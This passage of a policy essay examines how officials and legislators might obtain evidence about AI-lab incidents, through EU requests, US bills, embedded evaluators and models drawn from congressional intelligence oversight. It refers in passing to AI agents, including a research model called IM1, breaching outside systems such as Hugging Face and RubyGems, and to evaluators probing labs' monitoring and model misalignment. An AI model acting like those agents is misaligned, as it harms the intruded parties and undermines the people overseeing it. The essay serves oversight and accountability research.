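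Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could have requested information about the model before the incident, and perhaps the logs after it if they were needed for testing. But an official would have had to know that something had happened to request the logs. None of the five regimes would have guaranteed legislators access to any transcripts.

### How officials have used these powers

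Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The office labelled each one a "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only for a misleading answer. The AI Act also allows fines for not answering, so the label may reflect a gentle start more than a limit on the office's power.

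In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), adds that the requests concerned the summer's intrusions and that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Casar also found the replies he received insufficient, but he could only write another letter, while the Commission could follow up with a fine. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so the Commission may yet have to defend its authority.

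OpenAI's record under the reporting duty is mixed. It filed an incident report about the German website where its agents had gathered, and a Commission spokesperson stressed the need to be precise about remedial measures. But neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had detected those agents, so the report required by law covered something already public.

OpenAI did not report another incident, in May, involving RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Herbosch's article, which the Institute for Law & AI also carries, notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian Medicare portal to the AI Office. Uncertainty about the duty's scope and fear of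 liability may each explain some of this. The Commission has tried to reduce that fear by giving an assurance, noted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These cases weaken the claim that a legal duty ends a developer's discretion. Someone at the company still has to decide whether an event meets the definition of a reportable incident, and a company that would rather not report can read that definition narrowly. A power to request information helps with this problem, since the AI Office can ask about RubyGems whether or not the incident was reportable. But officials can't ask about an event they haven't heard of, so a duty to report is still needed. Of the five regimes, only the EU's clearly combines that duty with a general power to request information. The FRONTIER Act would come close for the largest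 developers, through their auditors.

The public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent California a report under SB 53, because the company never told Casar which agencies it had informed. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could use the answers to his subpoena to check whether a report was due.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

SB 53 has survived several attempts to displace laws like it. In December 2025, President Trump backed a push to add a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but it failed after other Republicans objected (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). The same month, Trump issued an executive order warning states against regulating AI. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating it anyway, according to ABC News (2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

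The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then, and argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither a president nor an agency can erase these state laws. Its argument is well supported in the case of the executive order, which cannot by itself override a state statute. Congress can override state statutes, however, and the FRONTIER Act would override these.

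Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted, or displaced, more state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release in June. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption. The introduced bill preempts state law on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those subjects cover the provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act that give officials evidence. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so Alabama's subpoena, which rests on a deceptive trade practices law, would probably survive.

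Supporters of a legal right disagree about whether this is a good trade. Public Citizen's letter asked Congress to preserve the states' authority to adopt stronger protections. Trahan wants "a single, clear national standard", and her co-sponsor Scott Peters objects to a "fifty-state patchwork". On access to evidence alone, the federal bill offers more than California's law does, with a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident and an auditor who can read the logs.

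The timing is a problem, though, because preemption would begin when the bill became law, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel and developers would have a year to arrange their first audits. For up to six months, a developer might not have to report incidents to anyone in the United States. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* described the same danger in June and gave a reason to think the gap could last: four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials had not settled what counts as one. A short clause delaying preemption would fix most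 of this.

Congress has not passed either bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed Obernolte's bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January unless they become law first. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democratic victories could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

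### Who would read the evidence

Most of these laws send evidence to an executive agency, which gives little to legislators such as Casar or Blumenthal. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive an annual report of anonymised and aggregated incidents, starting by 1 January 2028, with trade secrets and security details removed. It would learn specifics only if the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Four committees would then receive the order and any technical assessment within three days. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission, but not the European Parliament, demand records. California is a partial exception because its emergency office may, but does not have to, send incident reports to the Legislature.

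An agency is arguably better placed than a legislator to read the evidence first. It can employ specialists, follow a company for years and act on what it finds, while a legislator has few technical staff and cannot order a company to stop using a model. But the agency may ignore a warning or become too close to the companies, and an anonymised total would not reveal either failing. A committee could subpoena the agency's copy, but it would then be in a dispute with the executive branch over the same records it could not get from the developer.

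The sponsors have a partial reply. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) emphasises that state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports and sue to enforce the law. Incident reports would then go to officials whom the president does not appoint, including some from the other party. The largest developers would also have to publish redacted versions of their auditors' reports within 30 days. In Trahan's collection of endorsements, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says this would keep Congress, the courts and the public informed.

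Members of Congress would learn only what was left in the report after redaction. The Under Secretary can review a redaction that looks too broad, and may inspect the full report to do so, but only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can start that review. Letting the chair or ranking member of a committee start one would be a small change, and it would let Congress have redactions checked without receiving the full report.

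Relying on summaries is a more basic weakness. California and the FRONTIER Act both ask developers to summarise their own assessments of internal risk, so the company chooses what to leave out, as it did in its replies to Casar. A summary of OpenAI's monitoring data written in June might honestly have described the alerts as routine. An official needs the underlying records to find such a mistake, but the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the work of reading them to auditors. Several of the Act's supporters see this as its main strength. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, also in Trahan's collection, expects outside evaluation to give "actual insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

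This arrangement also partly addresses the worry about staff, because licensed auditors would do the work at the developers' expense. The METR and Redwood team struggled to read the records of a single incident at one company. California's reports go to an office that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. The FRONTIER Act would create a specialised office but authorises no money for it, and lets it charge fees that cover only the cost of registering developers.

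Developers would choose those auditors as well as pay them. To limit the resulting pressure, the bill requires auditors to show independence from the industry before they get a licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would review each year whether they had stayed independent. Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" and called it a first step. He wanted a bill that could pass this Congress, and few members were likely to vote for a government office large enough to read the logs itself.

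## The case for outside evaluators working inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside specialists into their offices, although no law requires them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give a team of evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

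The argument for these arrangements starts from standoffs like the one Casar reached over the logs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead let evaluators see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, says a third party can review the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. If this works, the public no longer has to take the developer's word, and the victims' credentials stay inside the company.

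Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is inadequate because a model can do harm inside the company long before then, the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first two problems. OpenAI never released IM1, the research model mainly responsible, and its evaluations continued after its security systems had raised alerts. Someone testing only the final version of a public model would not have learned about either.

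Some supporters of inside evaluators want them to publish evidence as well as conclusions. Writing for herself and not for her employer, METR, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are too imprecise to verify and that the science of measuring these risks is immature, so two competent evaluators could read the same records and disagree. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can so that outside scientists can form their own views, competitors can copy safety practices that work, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

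How useful an evaluator's word is depends on the question. It is probably enough to establish when agents reached the internet. It is much less useful for establishing whether a model is trying to deceive its developer, because that dispute is over what the evidence means.

### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only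 in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than OpenAI's in 2025, when evaluators needed its written approval to publish. But not every evaluator at Anthropic gets them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks about an evaluator role for Hugging Face, which was a victim of another developer's agents.

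OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management, with employee-like access | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
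| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success); monitoring | First phase covers that one run |
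| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the evaluators, agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. The two organisations intend to follow this pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

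The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. IM1, the main actor in the Hugging Face attack, was such a model, so under this agreement Transluce could not have published anything it learned from testing it. Transluce could have reported what it learned to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Senator Blumenthal had asked about the same committee in September.

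Apollo's restriction on employee conversations is easier to defend, because a passing remark can be mistaken or unfair to a colleague. But the questions OpenAI left open in August were largely about people's decisions, and evaluators often learn about those by talking to the people involved. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

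Several of the agreements include this right to describe the limits of the work. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, calls such rights an essential part of the pilot. These rights make it harder for a company to quietly narrow an investigation and then cite the result as evidence that nothing is wrong, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

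The federal government has encouraged these arrangements but has not required them. On 29 September developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

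The Accord could still spread outside auditing well beyond the two companies that started it. But OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a company can meet its commitments to the White House without giving anyone the access that Amodei and Altman promised.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to this question at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that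 they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

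Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This is the situation that worries Cotra, because a second opinion would be especially useful and nobody outside can give one.

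Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is credible, but it creates a problem even when a company acts in good faith. Evidence of how a company has sped up its research is also what its competitors would most like to have, so stronger evidence of acceleration gives the company a better case for redacting it.

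For this assessment, Anthropic could also remove any non-public information, whereas the October announcement suggests that redactions are limited to a few agreed categories. The difference is presumably because the work had begun two months before the announcement. The newer terms may produce fuller reports, but Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, so it is unclear how much more of this evidence would have been published under them.

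METR's access revealed something no outsider could have found in the public record. Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it acknowledged that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

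The public sentence was not false, and the private version also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. But a legislator who read only the public version would have overestimated both how far Anthropic was from doubling its pace and how confident the company was about that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

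An October review of another part of the same report was similarly mixed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

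The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the best argument for admitting evaluators, since the public learned that the withheld material gave reason for concern. Readers still don't know what the examples were or how much weaker the monitoring is. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, but future evaluators should not have to depend on that restraint.

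METR had been more comfortable a year earlier, when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave it an unredacted report, an internal critique of that report and samples of test data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic then invited METR to publicly judge its redactions, which METR found relatively small and, on balance, reasonable. At METR's suggestion, the public report acknowledged that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the extra computing power behind one model. The estimate itself stayed private, which METR thought appropriate. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

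A report can have few redactions even if the company has not published most of its evidence, and without a visible redaction readers may not know that something is missing. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too weak to show much about the overall risk. The report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it summarised a good deal of non-public evidence without including it. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

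The reviews show that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. They don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, because in October 2025 and in both autumn 2026 reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The risk may simply have been low. Still, it is easier for a company to accept that its argument is weak but its conclusion is probably right than to accept that it should stop.

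Two shorter visits listed in METR's *Updates* found new vulnerabilities. In a three-week exercise, one METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In another exercise, a METR employee and a Redwood employee attacked part of OpenAI's. One or two outsiders with the right access can evidently find weaknesses that a developer's own staff have missed, which is useful even if the public never learns the details.

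### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in one way, because both groups see routine records and meet the staff who produce them, so they can notice problems that nobody has reported.

The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on authority. Examiners of American national banks work for a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The law lets them inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Their agency can also order the bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

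The comparison favours METR on one point, because METR publishes, whereas bank examiners report to their agency and the law generally keeps their reports from the public. Examiners can be effective in private because their agency has the power to act on what they find. An evaluator without that backing depends on publication for nearly all its influence, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken an examiner.

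Legal authority has not always made examiners assertive. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how the New York Fed had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, had been slow to press them on problems and were often afraid to speak up. One interviewee recalled seeing "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

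Beim's findings weaken the case for a legal right of access, because the New York Fed's supervisors already had statutory powers, but they seem to me to weaken the case for embedding evaluators more. If public employees with those powers came to see things as the banks did, evaluators who work in a developer's offices and need its permission to return have at least as much reason to do the same. Publication offers some protection, since outside scientists can notice a timid report, but that will be difficult when the company has redacted most of the important evidence.

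### Independence and staffing

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access, METR is too close to the people it evaluates, and METR has too few staff. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, so it could not consider the company's promise not to veto METR's reports, but none of its three complaints depends on that promise.

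METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That standard is a fair goal, but it would be hard to meet immediately because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and many of them know each other. Disclosing ties and rotating staff may be the best available option for now. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

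Money is less of a concern in METR's case. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce is also working unpaid. Goodfire's position is more delicate because its host, OpenAI, reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz, who cites the report, thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

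The complaint about staff numbers is harder to answer. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on one question at one company. Six people at Anthropic is already an improvement, and METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should pay for more staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

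Revocable access is the most serious of the three problems. It can influence an evaluator even if no company makes a threat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access, and a reputation for harshness at one could make the others hesitate. Expelling METR now would embarrass Anthropic, whose chief executive made the promise publicly, so the access is probably safe while people are paying attention. It is less safe in a few years, or when METR is about to publish something very damaging. More candour from METR would not fix this, but a law such as the FRONTIER Act could, by giving licensed auditors a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw.

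### What legislators would learn

Legislators cannot read the records that an embedded evaluator reads, and the evaluator is usually not allowed to share them. Legislators instead get a published report and sometimes a witness, such as Chris Painter of METR, who testified before the Senate.

An evaluator can also help an overseer ask better questions. Casar had to guess what records OpenAI and Anthropic might have. METR's table of redacted evidence gives a committee something close to a list of them, drawn up by people who have read the documents and know which ones affected their conclusions. For example, a committee could now ask Anthropic for the indicator behind the 1.97 figure. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which has the power to demand records. METR could presumably advise officials on what kinds of evidence to request without revealing anything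 confidential.

The agreements may also create new documents for a committee to seek. A named committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will have Transluce's unredacted findings. A subpoena for that report would be much narrower than a demand for every document relating to an incident, so OpenAI would find it harder to object that the request was too broad, though it could still object on other grounds.

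A company could use its evaluators as a reason not to answer anyone else. In its August reply to Casar, OpenAI had already referred him to the METR and Redwood investigation. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". Transluce and the other three organisations at OpenAI are there to study models, tests and monitoring. None of their announced scopes includes who decided to restart the evaluations on 8 July or why the warning in May went no further, so a committee that wants those answers will still have to get them from OpenAI.

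## The case for telling a few cleared legislators everything

Embedded evaluators read records that legislators ordinarily cannot. But Congress already has committees that read government secrets at least as sensitive as those records. A small group of legislators agrees to keep what it learns secret, and in return the agency it oversees loses the right to choose what to tell it.

The same bargain could cover the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to publish in 2026, because a committee could read them in confidence.

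### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress first tried the bargain with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it put nuclear energy under a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee it. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which examined the committee in 2004 as a possible model for intelligence oversight, reports that members insisted on getting information while a matter was still pending, which let them influence decisions instead of reviewing them afterwards.

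The committee also had unusual means to act on what it learned. It could send bills to the floor of both houses, and it averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most standing committees to ten. From 1951, the commission had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block them. These included plans to share restricted nuclear data with other countries. In 1954, Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about its nuclear work too, and let the committee classify its own documents.

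This exclusive access left the rest of Congress uninformed. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, served for eighteen years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

The committee also came to share most of the agency's goals. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied it in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission", meaning its dedication to developing nuclear power. As worries about reactor safety grew in the 1970s, the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". A law approved in September 1977 abolished the committee (U.S. Congress, 1977). If the critics were right, a lack of information did not cause the committee's bias, because no other committee knew as much about reactors. An AI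 committee could develop a similar bias if it mainly attracted members who wanted American developers to move faster.

### From a few trusted chairmen to permanent committees

Intelligence oversight was much weaker at first. From 1947 the CIA answered to small subcommittees of the armed services and appropriations committees, and only ten or twelve legislators had access to its information at any one time. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history published by the CIA, describes the chairmen as powerful, protective of the agency and too busy with the rest of the defence budget to study the agency's work. The subcommittees kept no proper records, and their few staff listened to briefings without asking probing questions.

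This was close to a system of telling a few trusted legislators, and an episode in 1973 showed how little it could achieve. The CIA compiled 693 pages on its own possible misdeeds, including domestic wiretaps and break-ins. William Colby, its incoming director, told the chairmen of both armed services committees and Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House subcommittee on the CIA. They all agreed not to make the matter public. Colby ended some of the practices himself, but Snider records no investigation by the legislators.

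The New York Times reported much of the material in December 1974. The next month, the Senate voted 82–4 to create an investigating committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and gave none of the old subcommittees' leaders a seat on it. The House first chose Nedzi to lead its own inquiry, but he stepped aside after the Times revealed that he had known about the compilation for a year.

Church's committee held 126 formal hearings and conducted over 800 interviews in fifteen months. Church asked for documents and access to staff, whereas Congress had previously summoned the CIA's director when it had questions. His committee found that the overseers' limited knowledge had allowed many of the abuses. Church considered a permanent intelligence committee the most important of its recommendations.

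Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, took over the House inquiry in July 1975 and asked whether intelligence was worth what taxpayers paid for it. To find out, he fought the CIA and the White House for the raw reports behind the agencies' predictions. His committee approved its final report without the security review it had promised. The House voted 246–124 to suppress the report, which then leaked. Pike's committee had recommended a permanent committee, but after this experience the House did not create one until July 1977, more than a year after the Senate.

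Senate Resolution 400, which passed 72–22 in May 1976, dealt with several weaknesses of the old system. The new committee's chairman and vice chairman could not also lead another major committee. Eight of its fifteen members had to come from four committees with related work, so those committees would not be shut out as Symington had been. Members could serve no more than eight years in a row, according to the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*. This limit was meant to stop them from growing too close to the agencies, but it also removed people just as they became expert. Barry Goldwater, then the committee's chairman, warned in 1984 that nine or ten members, including himself, would have to leave at once. The Senate dropped the limit in 2004.

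The resolution also protected the minority party. It gave the majority only one more seat than the minority and required the vice chairman to come from the minority. The committee's rules gave members of both parties the same access to information. The House committee was more partisan. Its seats reflected the balance of the whole House, each party had its own staff, and the rules did not promise equal access. An AI committee on the Senate's model would help legislators in the minority, such as Casar in 2026.

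### What agencies owe the committees

The Senate's resolution merely expressed an expectation that agencies would keep the committee fully and currently informed. President Carter ordered them to do so in 1978, and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 made it law. In exchange, the Act let the executive branch report covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) to two committees instead of eight.

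The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* requires the president to keep both intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The president must also make sure the committees promptly hear of any illegal activity and what the government is doing to correct it. Another section, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agencies to report significant failures in writing, without being asked, and to explain why they matter. Agencies must also give either committee any material on their intelligence activities that it requests for its work.

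In August 2026, Casar had to ask OpenAI whether there had been other breaches, and OpenAI gave him no count. A similar duty on AI developers to report significant failures would have required OpenAI to tell a committee about each serious breach as it was discovered, including the one at the Australian Medicare portal.

The intelligence agencies have some room to resist, because they must share information only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. But under another clause, they cannot cite the law as authority to withhold information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure. The committees have taken the 1980 wording to mean that an agency can negotiate how it shows them a sensitive document but cannot refuse to show it. In their early years, the committees were usually willing to limit the number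 of readers or leave the document with the agency. Developers would want a similar qualification, and a law that left its meaning vague would invite the same dispute.

Congress tightened the rules on covert action in 1991, after the Reagan administration had failed to tell the committees about arms sales to Iran. The president must now approve each covert action in writing and cannot approve one retroactively. The Iran-contra investigators had also wanted Congress to be notified within 48 hours, without exception. Reagan and George H. W. Bush objected that this was too rigid. After almost four years, Congress settled for keeping the rule that a president who gave no prior notice must inform it "in a timely fashion," and explained that this meant within a few days. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit on incident reports would be firmer than that, although developers could still argue about when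 the 72 hours began.

The committees also help control intelligence spending, which they authorise each year. Since 1986, agencies have not been allowed to spend money on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. They must also notify the committees before moving money to a different purpose. This gives the committees a way to punish evasion and makes a programme harder to hide, because someone eventually has to ask Congress to pay for it.

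### How the committees keep secrets and release them

Before the 1975 investigations, officials briefed legislators on intelligence but left no papers with them, because Congress had nowhere secure to store documents. Both permanent intelligence committees set up secure offices, meeting rooms and storage areas, and adopted rules for handling documents that were at least comparable to the executive branch's.

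Within two years the Senate committee had 50 staff and the House committee had 20. The Senate committee's staff needed security clearances that met standards approved by the CIA's director, who could comment on candidates but not veto them. Legislators have access without this vetting because voters elected them and their colleagues or party leaders chose them for the committee.

A CIA summary of the plans for a Senate committee says staff would have to swear not to disclose the committee's information, even after they left. In its views on Resolution 400, the CIA welcomed a ban on individual members and staff disclosing information about lawful intelligence activities. Penalties for a senator who broke the ban could include expulsion.

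The CIA also saw a benefit for itself, since a committee that understood its work could become "a powerful defender". The old subcommittees had been friendly but could not defend the agency in 1974, because they did not know what it had been doing. The prospect of such a defender may be the best argument to put to an AI developer, because if a company has behaved responsibly, legislators who have read its logs can vouch for its conduct far more convincingly than the company can.

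The committee can make some secrets public. Under the procedure described in the CIA's summary, it could notify the president that it intended to publish something, and the full Senate would vote if the president objected. A legislative history by the Congressional Research Service shows that one of the drafts of Resolution 400 also kept, in modified form, the right to override the president with the Senate's agreement. Without such a procedure, if legislators discovered something alarming, their promise of secrecy could mainly protect the agency they were investigating. Needing the Senate's agreement also makes a committee unlikely to publish a secret lightly.

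### Who hears about the most restricted programmes

Some secrets go to a smaller group than the full intelligence committees, and some go to other committees. This is called compartmented access, which limits information to named people or groups in addition to requiring the ordinary security clearance.

| Who is told | What they hear about | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Both full intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, significant failures and most covert actions | The ordinary rule |
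| Gang of Eight | An especially sensitive covert action | The president must find that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests make the limit essential |
| Intelligence and appropriations committees, and the four party leaders in Congress | Controlled access programmes (intelligence programmes with extra restrictions on who may know) | Briefings at least twice a year; notice before an agency creates one |
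| Armed services and appropriations committees | Special access programmes at the Pentagon | Yearly report on costs and milestones; notice and a 30-day wait before a programme starts |
| Chairs and ranking minority members of those committees and of the defence appropriations subcommittees | Details left out of the Pentagon's reports | The defence secretary must decide, case by case, that including them would harm national security |

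The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the Gang of Eight to the legislation of 1980. Its members are the party leaders of both houses and the chairs and ranking minority members of the intelligence committees. The group is an exception that applies only to covert action, though people sometimes use it as shorthand for the whole system. A law that gave AI evidence to eight leaders and nobody else would therefore be modeled on the exception rather than on the usual rule.

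Telling only a few legislators would also bring back a problem from before 1975, when the CIA's overseers had too little time for the job. Party leaders have very little time to read transcripts. The METR and Redwood team struggled with the records of a single incident, so a committee would need technical staff with the same access as its members.

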